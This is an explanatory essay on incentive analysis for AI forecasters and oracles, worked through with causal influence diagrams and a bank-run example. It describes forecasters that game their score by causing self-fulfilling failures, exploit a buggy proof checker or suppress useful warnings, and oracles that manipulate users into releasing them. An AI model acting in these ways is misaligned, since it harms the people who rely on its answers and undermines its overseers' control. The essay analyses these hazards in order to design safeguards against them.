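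The control incentive and value of control have different uses when a designer's diagram might be wrong. Suppose a clerk leaks the supposedly unread forecasts to depositors. The leak adds the missing arrows, so a forecaster that previously couldn't gain by changing the outcome now can. The 2019 paper makes a similar point with the game *Super Mario*, in which a player can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves, a route to the score that the designers of a learning system would be unlikely to draw. So it makes sense to use the control incentive to predict behaviour in a given diagram, and value of control to decide which missing arrows to guard against most carefully.

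### Whether the effect is the reason for the report

The definition of a control incentive uses "≠", so the decision's effect on a variable must change the score but may lower it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) therefore describes the definition as a test of whether optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)". The definition is open to the objection that a nonzero effect doesn't show that the agent is aiming for that effect.

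Another bank shows that the objection is sound. This one will fail with probability 0.95 if left alone. When the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.50 or more, a regulator attempts a rescue, which lowers the probability only to 0.90. The best report is then 0.90, with an expected penalty of 0.09. The forecaster could prevent the rescue by reporting 0.49, but the inaccuracy of that report would raise the expected penalty to about 0.259.

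If we score the forecaster on a report of 0.90 but use the outcome that a report of 0.49 would produce, the expected penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.05. Because the penalty changes, there is a control incentive on the outcome. But the forecaster reports 0.90 despite the rescue, which worsens its score by making the bank's fate less certain.

Work on intention offers a stricter test. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would have had no reason to act once the effect was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues build on this with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming to him anyway. The loss of the car is a side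 effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to burn without it.

Carey calls this *additive* intent, because the test adds the effect to an alternative policy, and defines a *subtractive* counterpart that removes the effect from the chosen one. Let π be the chosen policy and π′ an alternative with a lower expected score. For a single variable X, the conditions are:

- additive: the expected score of π′, with X as it would be under π, is at least the expected score of π;
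- subtractive: the expected score of π, with X as it would be under π′, is at most the expected score of π′.

The full definitions apply these conditions to sets of variables because an agent can have several reasons for one action. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset would satisfy the conditions, which excludes side effects.

Neither condition holds for the bank in deep trouble. If the rescue were certain, a report of 0.49 would still incur a penalty of about 0.258, much more than 0.09, so there is no additive intent. If the report of 0.90 lost its effect, its penalty would be 0.05, much less than 0.259, so there is no subtractive intent. Comparing 0.90 with any other report gives the same results. The objection is therefore answered in the work on intent, where the rescue is a side effect, even though it counts under the definition of a control incentive.

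For the original sound bank, however, the two tests give different results, as the figures in the table of newspaper and envelope copies show. The subtractive test keeps the report of 0.99 but removes its effect on the outcome. The penalty becomes 0.882, which is worse than the 0.09 for an honest report, so by this test the forecaster intends to influence the outcome. The additive test pairs the honest report of 0.10 with the outcome that 0.99 would have produced. The penalty is 0.802, much worse than the 0.0099 for reporting 0.99 with its effect intact, so by this test there is no intent. No other alternative report passes the additive test either.

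That verdict is hard to accept, since the forecaster does better than an honest one only because its report ruins the bank. The additive test works for Bob because he has no use for the fire once the insurance money is secure. A forecaster, however, still needs its report to match the result, even when that result is guaranteed. If the bank were certain to fail, 0.99 would still be an accurate answer, and the forecaster would have no reason to change it. Carey notes that subtractive intent is closer than additive intent to a control incentive, and it also seems to be the better account of intent for forecasters.

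Intent also depends on the alternatives with which an action is compared, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the *reference set*. In their example, a person chooses between two equally paid jobs and takes the one that would impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job he intends only to impress her. Similarly, the bank forecaster reports 0.99 rather than 0.10 because of the run on the bank, but it reports 0.99 rather than 0.98 only because 0.99 is more accurate, since the depositors would flee in either case.

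Ward and colleagues criticize Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome because it allows an agent to intend something it has no power over. In their example, a video recommender earns its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the recommender intends this even though it cannot affect whether the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition considers each setting of the random inputs separately. On ten of the hundred draws, a sound bank would fail whatever the newspaper printed, so under this definition the forecaster cannot intend those failures.

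Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas control incentives depend on how the world actually works. A forecaster might learn to report 0.99 because banks with that forecast always fail, without ever connecting the failures with the newspaper. There is a control incentive on the outcome, and the forecaster makes the reports that the incentive favours. But it doesn't intend to influence the outcome, because in its own model the report doesn't affect the bank.

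Because it is hard to tell what a trained system believes, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version of their test. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, it urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user help.

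The behavioural test has trouble with forecasters for the same reason as the additive one. If an auditor guaranteed the bank's failure, the forecaster would still report 0.99 and would appear to have no intent. The auditor would learn more by ensuring that the report had no influence (for instance, by keeping it out of the newspaper), telling the forecaster so, and checking whether the report for a sound bank fell to 0.10. It is also hard in practice to guarantee one thing without changing others. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about, but someone applying the test naively would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

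These disagreements don't matter for ruling incentives out. Ward and colleagues prove that their kind of intent has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. If neither the diagram nor the forecaster's own model contains a directed path from the report through the outcome to the score, the forecaster has no control incentive on the outcome and neither kind of intent to influence it. The objection applies only when there is such a path. The diagram then shows that a control incentive is possible, but even a calculation that confirms one doesn't establish whether the forecaster gains from the effect or merely tolerates it.

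### Side effects

An honest forecast can also change things that don't affect its score. Suppose the newspaper prints the forecasts and depositors ignore them, but the bank's share price falls as the forecast rises. The best reports are again 0.10 and 0.40, and they move the share price. The price doesn't affect whether the bank fails or how the forecast scores, so the forecaster has no control incentive on the price and no intent to influence it.

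Carey defines the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. Given a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold above zero, there is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between the variable's value and its value under the baseline is greater than the threshold. If the baseline forecaster reports 0.25 for every bank, the optimal reports lower the share price of weak banks and raise that of sound ones relative to the baseline, so there is an impact incentive on the price. There is no impact incentive on the price if the baseline is the honest policy itself.

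The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is weaker than the one for a control incentive. The variable and some utility node must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not lie on a path to the utility node. Because forecasts are published for people to act on, an informative forecast that people read will usually meet this condition for many variables, and a designer could remove every impact incentive only by producing a forecast that nobody used.

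For the self-fulfilling forecast, the two incentives coincide. Compared with honest reporting, publishing a forecast of 0.99 changes the outcome in 89 of the 100 draws for a sound bank and in 59 for a weak bank. The forecast causes these failures and scores well because of them.

One remedy for unwanted side effects is an *impact measure*, an extra penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. Carey points out that this gives the agent a control incentive on the variable, because the variable now affects the score. If the forecaster were also penalized for moving the share price, by half the squared difference between its report and 0.25, its best reports would be 0.15 for a sound bank and 0.35 for a weak one. It would disturb the market less, but it would not report its true estimate for either bank.

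## Which diagrams give a response incentive without a control incentive

Both diagrams admit a response incentive on the evidence, but only the published diagram admits a control incentive on the outcome. They differ only in the path from the report through the readers to the outcome, which the unread diagram lacks. Comparing the two graphical criteria shows why a designer should cut that path and keep the other arrows.

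### The target structure

Response incentives depend mainly on paths into the report, but they also require a directed path from the report to the score, as Carey and colleagues state explicitly in their 2020 version. Control incentives depend mainly on paths out of the report, since a control incentive on a variable requires a directed path from the report to the score that passes through that variable.

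To make the report depend on the evidence without creating a control incentive on the outcome, a designer must break the path D → … → Y → U either before or after the outcome. Breaking it after the outcome would make the score independent of what happened to the bank. The forecaster would then respond to the evidence only if something else, such as an assessor's opinion, linked the evidence to the score, and it would be predicting that instead. So the break has to come before the outcome. The response criterion still requires a path from the report to the score, and the simplest one that bypasses the outcome is a direct arrow.

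The target structure therefore has four features:

1. evidence that is informative about the outcome, as in E ← C → Y;
2. an arrow from the report to the score;
3. an arrow from the outcome to the score;
4. no directed path from the report to the outcome.

The unread diagram has all four. The evidence E can also be a cause of the outcome Y, as when the forecaster and the depositors hear the same rumour. An arrow from E to Y still does not let the report affect Y.

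The fourth feature rules out a control incentive. The other three allow a response incentive but don't guarantee one, so a designer who is confident the diagram's arrows are correct still has to check that the forecaster is useful.

### Some control has to remain

The target structure leaves only the control incentive on the score. A short proof shows that no design can remove this incentive and still have a response incentive on anything.

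Suppose a model has no control incentive on the score. For the score itself, the nested counterfactual reduces to U_d, the score that report d would receive. So for every observation that can occur and every report d,

E[U_d | observation] = E[U | observation].

Every report then has the same expected score, so every policy is optimal, including one that always reports 0.50. That policy does not respond to any variable, so no variable has a response incentive.

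We get the same answer from the graph. The response check counts only scores downstream of the report, so if there are no such scores, step 2 deletes every information link.

For a sound bank in the unread model, the expected penalty is 0.09 if the forecaster reports 0.10 and 0.18 if it reports 0.40. The forecaster reports accurately because doing so halves its expected penalty. If a designer also removed the forecaster's influence over its own score, it would have no reason to be accurate. The aim is therefore to limit the forecaster's control to its score.

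How safe that is depends on what the arrow from D to U stands for. In the bank example, it stands for subtracting the result from the report and squaring the difference. A more detailed diagram might include the copy of the report in the scorer's file and the difference between that copy and the result. The forecaster would have control incentives on both, but neither would be a concern. If the intermediate steps included a person who reads the report and decides how good it is, the forecaster could also gain by influencing that person.

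### Four combinations

The two incentives can occur together, separately or not at all. The following table gives a design for each case.

| Design | Response incentive on what the forecaster observes? | Control incentive on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper publishes the forecast, and the developers score it on the result | possible | possible |
| The developers score the forecast on a result that was fixed beforehand | possible | ruled out |
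| A newspaper publishes the forecast, but the forecaster sees only a lottery number | ruled out | possible |
| The forecaster gets the same reward whatever happens | ruled out | ruled out |

The forecaster that sees only a lottery number knows nothing about the particular bank, but it can still control whether the bank fails. If it publishes the average failure rate of 0.25, its expected penalty is 0.1875. If it publishes 0.99, depositors flee and its expected penalty falls to 0.0099.

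Constant reward removes both incentives but doesn't make the forecaster safe. Every policy is optimal, including publishing 0.99 for every bank, so the forecaster's behavior depends on how it acquired its policy. In the unread model, by contrast, the strictly proper score makes 0.10 and 0.40 the only optimal reports, so an optimal forecaster publishes them however it acquired its policy.

### Supervised learning as a diagram

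The most common design with the target structure is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws it as a question-answering system. The question is the input, such as an image or a borrower's file, and the system's answer is the decision. The score is based on comparing that answer with a label. Something other than the system produces the labels, so no arrow runs from the answer to the label.

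Suppose the developers train the bank forecaster on old files that record whether each bank failed. Each bank's condition affected both its file and its outcome, which gives the fork E ← C → Y. Arrows run from the report and the recorded outcome to the score. The banks failed or survived before the forecaster existed, so its reports cannot have affected the outcomes. A forecaster that scores as well as possible on these files reports 0.10 for sound banks and 0.40 for weak ones.

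Automatic proof checking has the same structure. The system receives a theorem and proposes a proof, which a program then checks. The system has to respond to the theorem, since a proof of one theorem rarely proves another, but nothing it writes can change whether the theorem is true. It has a control incentive on the program's verdict, which is the score. If a bug made the program accept invalid proofs, the system would therefore have an incentive to exploit it.

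After training, people may read the system's answers and act on them. Everitt and colleagues argue that the system still acts as if its answer had no effect on the label, because that was true when it learned its policy. Such a system can still do damage. Suppose a third kind of bank fails with probability 0.92 if left alone. The forecaster trained on old files reports 0.92, the newspaper prints it, depositors withdraw their money, and the probability of failure rises to 0.99. The forecaster had no incentive to cause the extra failures, which are a side effect of an honest report.

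The effect can be much larger in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, but their tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. The model's training gives it no control incentive on survival, and the harm comes from how the hospital uses accurate predictions.

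*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) aims for the same separation in much more capable systems. In its design, the current training run receives no training signal from the consequences of the predictor's deployed outputs. The predictor may still know about those consequences and forecast them accurately. This fits the target structure, which restricts what affects the score, not what the forecaster understands. The paper leaves open whether training might produce dangerous, imperfect predictors before it reaches the intended one.

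### Solving the published bank

The published diagram allows both incentives, but the bank model with that diagram has only one. The expected penalties for the relevant reports are as follows.

| Published report | Sound bank | Weak bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best report is 0.99 for both kinds of bank. Even the least accurate report that starts a run, 0.90, has a lower average penalty than the best report that doesn't. The only optimal policy is therefore to publish 0.99 every time, which reduces the average penalty from 0.165 to 0.0099 and raises the share of banks that fail from 25% to 99%.

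Under this policy, the report would stay at 0.99 even if somebody changed the evidence from "sound" to "weak", so neither the evidence nor the bank's condition has a response incentive. Observing the evidence lowered the average penalty by 0.0225 when nobody read the forecast, but now it doesn't lower the penalty at all. The control incentive has removed the response incentive, because a forecaster that can make the outcome nearly certain gains nothing from evidence about what the outcome would otherwise have been.

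The result depends on how deadly a run is. Let r be the probability that a bank fails once its depositors flee. When r is below 0.90, the best report that starts a run is 0.90, and its expected penalty is

(0.90 − r)² + r(1 − r) = 0.81 − 0.8r.

Starting a run on a weak bank is worthwhile if this is less than 0.24, which requires r to be above about 0.71. For a sound bank, r has to be above 0.90.

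If r is 0.80, the forecaster does best to publish 0.10 for a sound bank and 0.90 for a weak one. It then has both a response incentive and a control incentive, and it uses the evidence to choose which banks to push toward failure. A forecaster's response to the facts is therefore no evidence that it doesn't influence them.

In the American newspaper records described earlier, 59% of runs on the weakest tenth of banks ended in failure. If r were 0.59, the forecaster would lose 0.338 by starting a run and would do better to report honestly. The model would still have a control incentive on the outcome by the formal definition, but the forecaster would gain by avoiding runs.

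### What a calibration check can show

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. An auditor who looks only at published forecasts cannot use calibration to tell the manipulating policy from the honest one, because 0.10, 0.40 and 0.99 are all fixed points, meaning that if any of them is published, the event then has that probability.

However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others never scores best. For a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the highest or the lowest. If the penalty is squared error, its expected value at a fixed point p is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. This gives the forecaster an incentive to choose the fixed point at which the event is most predictable.

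The forecaster is perfectly calibrated partly because, in this example, every report from 0.90 upwards has the same effect on depositors. Once the run has started, the forecaster can improve its score only by matching the new failure rate. If each small increase in the report frightened a few more depositors, exaggerating would improve the score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the outcome depends smoothly on the report, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. On the curve in their bank-run example, the squared penalty is lowest for a report of 1.00, which leads to a run with probability 0.946. An auditor with enough cases could detect that gap, though it would look like ordinary overconfidence.

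Comparing published forecasts with unpublished ones is more informative. Suppose the newspaper withholds a randomly chosen half of the forecasts. The honest policy is calibrated in both halves because its reports never start a run. The manipulating policy is calibrated only in the published half, because only 25% of banks fail when its report of 0.99 is withheld.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple medical setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment. Suppose a model was calibrated on past records and doctors then use it to decide whom to treat. It stays calibrated only if nobody's treatment changed, or if the changes made no difference to the patients affected. Loss of calibration therefore shows that a forecast had an effect, which may be good or bad. If a regulator used accurate forecasts to rescue weak banks, fewer than 40% of the banks with a report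 of 0.40 would fail, and the forecaster would look worse because people had made good use of it.

Another common measure, discrimination, describes how well the forecasts separate the banks that fail from those that survive. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing bank had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen surviving one, with ties counted as half. The honest policy scores 0.70. The forecaster that ruins only weak banks, in the version where runs are fatal 80% of the time, scores about 0.85, because it has widened the difference between weak and sound banks. The medical study finds the same pattern: the discrimination of harmful models can improve after doctors start to use them. It therefore recommends a trial that gives only some randomly chosen carers access to the model and then compares how the patients fare.

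### Where a forgotten path can enter

A designer can miss a path from the report to the outcome in several places.

A forecast can affect its own label through the people who read it. Everitt and colleagues describe an online system that predicts share prices and gets its labels after people have traded on its predictions. It looks like ordinary supervised learning, except that the prediction comes before the label and can affect it. It is therefore useful to check whether each label was already fixed when the forecaster answered.

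Readers can also respond to the forecaster's general rule before the forecaster issues any particular report. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that borrowers who know that a model predicts credit risk may change their finances to suit it, so that the model stops working. A bank that knew the forecaster looked only at its cash reserves on 31 December might borrow cash for the day. A diagram with one report node doesn't show this influence, because it comes from the rule rather than the individual report. The designer needs a separate node for the choice of rule, with an arrow from it to the bank's accounts.

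The forecast may also affect how a person or source records the outcome, without affecting the event itself. This matters because the scorer compares the report with the record. Suppose no depositor sees the forecast, but three-quarters of weak banks' failures are forced mergers, which a clerk may record either as failures or as survivals. The clerk records them as survivals if the forecast was 0.20 or less, and as failures otherwise. A report of 0.10 on a weak bank then leads to a recorded failure rate of 10% and an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the honest report of 0.40. The forecaster does best to report 0.10 for every bank, ignoring the evidence, and its forecasts exactly match the recorded failure rate. It has a control incentive on the record but none on whether the bank fails.

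Another system may still use a forecast that no person reads. Everitt and colleagues model a proposal for building AI out of many limited services, in which one service can use another's output as its input. For example, a lending program might cut off credit to any bank with a high forecast, and the bank might fail as a result. The forecaster's developers could diagram their own product accurately and still leave out the lending program, which belongs to somebody else. The program belongs in the same place in the diagram as the readers, between D and Y.

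A designer's choice of utility node can also conceal a path. Carey describes a learning system that chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. If the utility node is the actual reward, the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state of the world. If it is the estimated reward, the system's effect on the next state appears to be only a side effect, even though both diagrams describe the same physical machine.

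The bank forecaster's developers could make this mistake if they didn't want to wait a year for each result. They might train a second model on past published forecasts to estimate the penalty that each report will receive, and use the estimate as the score. The diagram then has an arrow from the report to the estimated score and no path through the outcome. But if the estimates are accurate, the second model has learned how well self-fulfilling forecasts score, so it gives a report of 0.99 an estimated penalty of 0.0099, and the forecaster publishes that report. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that if a system recommends posts and earns its reward from predicted clicks, the predictions must be of what the user would click on with their original opinions, unaffected by earlier posts.

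### Later questions

A forecaster trained to minimise its total penalty over several questions may gain by influencing its later work, even if no report can affect the outcome it predicts.

Suppose the forecaster answers questions about two banks in turn, and depositors see neither answer. A regulator reads the first report. If it is 0.50 or more, the regulator inspects the second bank and gives the forecaster the usual evidence about it. Otherwise the forecaster gets no evidence about the second bank and reports 0.25.

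If the first bank is weak, the penalties are as follows.

| First report | Expected penalty, first bank | Expected penalty, second bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.1875 | 0.4275 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.415 |

The forecaster does best by exaggerating. It loses 0.01 on the first question but gains 0.0225 on the second, because it can tell what kind of bank it is dealing with. For a sound first bank, the forecaster would lose an extra 0.16 by reporting 0.50, which is more than it would gain from the evidence.

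The path is D₁ → E₂ → D₂ → U₂, where E₂ is the later evidence, D₂ is the later report and U₂ is its score. The forecaster has a control incentive on the later evidence when it makes the first report. If we keep that report at 0.50 but give the forecaster the blank file that a report of 0.40 would have produced, the total penalty rises from 0.415 to 0.4375. Neither report affects whether either bank fails, so a designer who looked only for paths from each report to its own outcome would miss this incentive.

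The first report might also influence which question comes next. If a forecaster could get the regulator to ask about a sound bank instead of a weak one, it would gain 0.15, much more than it gained from the evidence.

When a diagram has several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policies at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two digits, where the second digit matters only if the first is right. Similarly, the forecaster has no incentive to use the first report to attract evidence if its policy for the second bank is to report 0.25 whatever the evidence. Carey shows that a designer can still rule out incentives without knowing these policies, by taking each report in turn, treating all the others as chance nodes and applying the usual criterion. If no directed path runs from the first report through the later evidence to a score that counts towards the total, no later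 policy creates the incentive.

Scoring each report only on its own question would remove the later score from the first report's objective and make 0.40 the best first report again. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes an absent incentive from one hidden from the learner. It defines an incentive as present whenever a behaviour would improve performance, and a short-sighted training algorithm may keep the learner from discovering this. Exaggerating the first report would still lower the total penalty by 0.0125, so if the developers judge the forecaster by that total, any part of the development process that selects for a lower total could favour exaggeration.

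## Why question-answering systems need both properties

Many researchers want a general question-answering system that, like the unread forecaster, bases its answers on the evidence but gains nothing by changing the outcome. Their interest grew out of proposals to make very capable AI safe by limiting it to answering questions.

### Oracles

Researchers call such a system an *oracle*, a name that LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and argue that even an AI this limited is hard to make safe. They discuss physical security, the risk that the oracle manipulates its users, and which questions are safe to ask.

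Bostrom returned to oracles in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary, the book counts calculators as oracles for a narrow field. It also distinguishes oracles that are only tools from those that are rational agents confined to answering questions. Such an agent can still use its answers to pursue a goal. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* objects that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

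The 2019 paper on agent incentives by Everitt and colleagues gives a more ordinary example, in which a trader asks what a share will cost in a week. Everyone who hears the answer takes it into account when trading, so an answer that would have been right if nobody had heard it may turn out wrong. In the paper's bankruptcy example, the answer instead causes the outcome it predicts.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it more reward than any true answer could. Its designers could switch it off every time, without rewarding it, before anyone read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this safe but "totally useless", because, like the constant reward described earlier, it removes the incentive to answer well along with the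 incentive to manipulate. Removing the incentive to manipulate is easy, but doing so while still getting informative answers is much harder.

### The argument

The argument for combining the two properties has four premises.

1. An answer informs its reader only if it would have been different had the relevant facts been different.
2. Readers usually cannot check an answer before they act on it, so they depend on what the system's training rewarded.
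3. Readers act on answers, so answers affect the world.
4. If an answer affects the outcome that sets its score, it may score best because of that effect.

If readers depend on the reward to make answers informative, the reward has to favour answers that vary with the facts, which requires a response incentive. If an answer can score best by changing the outcome, the designer also has to break the path from the answer through the outcome to the score. The published bank forecaster lacks both properties. It scores best by reporting 0.99 for every bank, so its answers do not vary with the facts, and they can still improve its score by changing the outcomes.

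None of this is true of every question, and the exceptions show where the combination matters.

### Answers that readers can check

Readers can check some answers for themselves, such as mathematical proofs. A reader's notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mention that even an untrustworthy oracle could supply answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. But a probability can't be verified this way, because a bank's survival is compatible with both a 0.10 and a 0.40 chance of failure. Other answers take too long to check. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues consider the question of how to secure a healthy climate in 100 years. Following the advice for a century before scoring it would probably be too slow for training, and bad advice would be harmful.

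Reading the system's reasoning may not help much either. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading AI models to answer 30 open questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. Attempts that contained errors, such as overstated evidence or illogical steps, predicted the outcome about as often as attempts without them, so a reader who spotted one would have learned little about whether the forecast was right.

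### Outcomes that ignore the forecast

Some questions, such as when the next eclipse will occur, have outcomes that a forecast cannot change. A designer can publish every answer to these questions and score it against the result without creating a control incentive on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend such questions for oracles whose answers people will read.

A system that answers all kinds of questions is harder to limit to safe ones. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that gives language models new questions about future events every day. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Another is which words Google will use in its next earnings call, and an executive who read that forecast could choose to say one of the predicted words.

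An oracle's influence can also be too weak to change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best had the oracle said nothing is still best when people read it. By the earlier calculations, the bank question passes this test if 59% of runs are fatal, but fails it for weak banks if 80% are.

The distortion in a forecast can grow much faster than the forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose a weak bank has a 0.40 probability of failure, and publishing a forecast moves that probability toward the reported value by a fixed fraction of the difference. If the fraction is one tenth, the report with the lowest expected penalty is 0.39, and its penalty is only about 0.0001 lower than that of an honest 0.40. If the fraction is one half, the report with the lowest expected penalty is 0.00. The bank then fails with probability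 0.20, so the forecast has helped the bank but is badly wrong.

Safety also depends on the range of answers a system can give. The bank forecaster has only 101 reports to choose from, but *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may well choose words that make its answer come true. A question may therefore be safe to answer with a number but unsafe to answer with an essay.

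### Warnings that are meant to change events

Users sometimes want an answer to change events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, because they hope to prevent what the answer predicts. A system with no incentive to influence events might seem useless for this purpose.

Scoring a forecaster on outcomes it can influence may discourage useful warnings. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.95 if left alone. A regulator will rescue it if the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.90 or more, and the rescue lowers the probability to 0.50. An honest forecast of 0.95 then has an expected penalty of 0.4525, because it prompts the rescue that makes failure less likely. A forecast of 0.89 prompts no rescue and has an expected penalty of 0.0511, so the forecaster does better by withholding the warning that would have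 helped the bank.

If the developers scored the forecaster only on similar banks whose forecasts nobody saw, its best report would be 0.95. The regulator would read that report and rescue the bank, so the forecast would still change the outcome, but the forecaster would not score higher for having that effect.

We can tell the two kinds of influence apart by asking whether the best report would change if readers reacted differently. Suppose the regulator started rescuing banks at a forecast of 0.80. The forecaster scored on published outcomes would lower its report from 0.89 to 0.79 to avoid triggering a rescue, while the forecaster scored on unread forecasts would still report 0.95.

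The drawback of this solution is that the figure of 0.95 applies only if nobody acts on the forecast. A depositor who wants to know the bank's chances with the rescue included would need a different answer.

### Language models trained on real events

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Most of these projects score the model's answers against the actual outcome, so it matters whether that outcome was already fixed when the model answered.

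In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the events were over before training began, so the model's answers could not affect the outcomes. The model was trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and a second experiment added 100,000 generated ones. For each question, the model saw news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability and was penalized by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The paper calls the training "online" only because the model saw each question once, in chronological order.

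In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write roughly 52,000 questions from old news articles because they considered waiting for events too slow. Here too, the outcomes were fixed beforehand.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also generated all its questions and outcomes before training began. A separate language model determined what had happened without seeing the forecasts, so a forecast, unlike the clerk's in the earlier example, could not affect how its own outcome was recorded. Training reduced the average squared penalty from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The combination is therefore practical, because a model can learn to give much more informative answers from outcomes it could not influence.

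In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to do its own research. The model searches an archive limited to articles available by the forecast date, and answers the same question on several dates. It is trained in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events and hides their outcomes from the model. Again, the outcomes were fixed before the model answered.

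Using past events creates a different problem, because information about the outcome can leak into the evidence. If an old bank file contained a news article about the bank's collapse, the forecaster could ignore everything else in the file, report a probability of 1.00, and get a perfect score without learning to forecast. Chandak and colleagues found that their model became worse at forecasting when they trained it without removing such leaks.

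FutureWorld, by contrast, uses outcomes that are not yet fixed. At 8 p.m. it has the model forecast events that should be settled the next day, and it stores the forecasts. The next evening it looks up the results, calculates the squared penalties and updates the model. The procedure doesn't include publishing the forecasts, so they probably don't affect the events. But this depends on the forecasts staying private, whereas training on past events rules out such an effect even if the forecasts are made public.

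Developers could also combine live training with published forecasts, which would add a path for the report to influence its outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues write that feedback from deployed models is "under active exploration", though they did not test it.

Chai and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving the outcome out of the score. Another language model grades the forecaster's research and reasoning, so it doesn't matter whether the outcome is fixed. The forecaster has a control incentive on the grade but not on the event. It still had a squared penalty of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, better than the other AI systems tested and close to the human figure of 0.134. This shows that a forecaster can learn to predict well from another model's grades, at least when the grading standards reward good forecasting.

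### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, is meant to combine the two properties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests asking it how likely an event would be if its answer had no influence on reality, for example because someone deleted the answer immediately. But if that assumption contradicts what the predictor learned from its data, the probability may be undefined and any answer could look valid. The paper therefore suggests having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer could do harm, without changing the answer itself.

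The 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, requires the developers to train the predictor on a fixed dataset, so the outcomes in it are settled before the predictor answers. Outcomes that its published answers affect may enter a larger dataset later, but only for a new training run. The developers must also choose between versions of the predictor by their performance on the fixed data. If they chose the version that proved most accurate after release, they could favour one that made its own predictions come true.

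Because the predictor can still forecast the effects of publication, it could work out that reports about a sound bank have two fixed points, 0.10 and 0.99. In the proposed design, separate program code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, rather than by which report scores best. The developers could therefore write a rule that prefers the report under which the bank survives.

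The follow-up sets out requirements and proves results under stated assumptions. It doesn't report a trained system, so, unlike the language-model forecasters, it provides no evidence yet of how well the approach works in practice.

### Harm that remains

A forecaster can have both properties and still do damage. In the earlier example of the bank with a 0.92 chance of failure, an honest report can start a run even though the score doesn't reward the forecaster for causing one.

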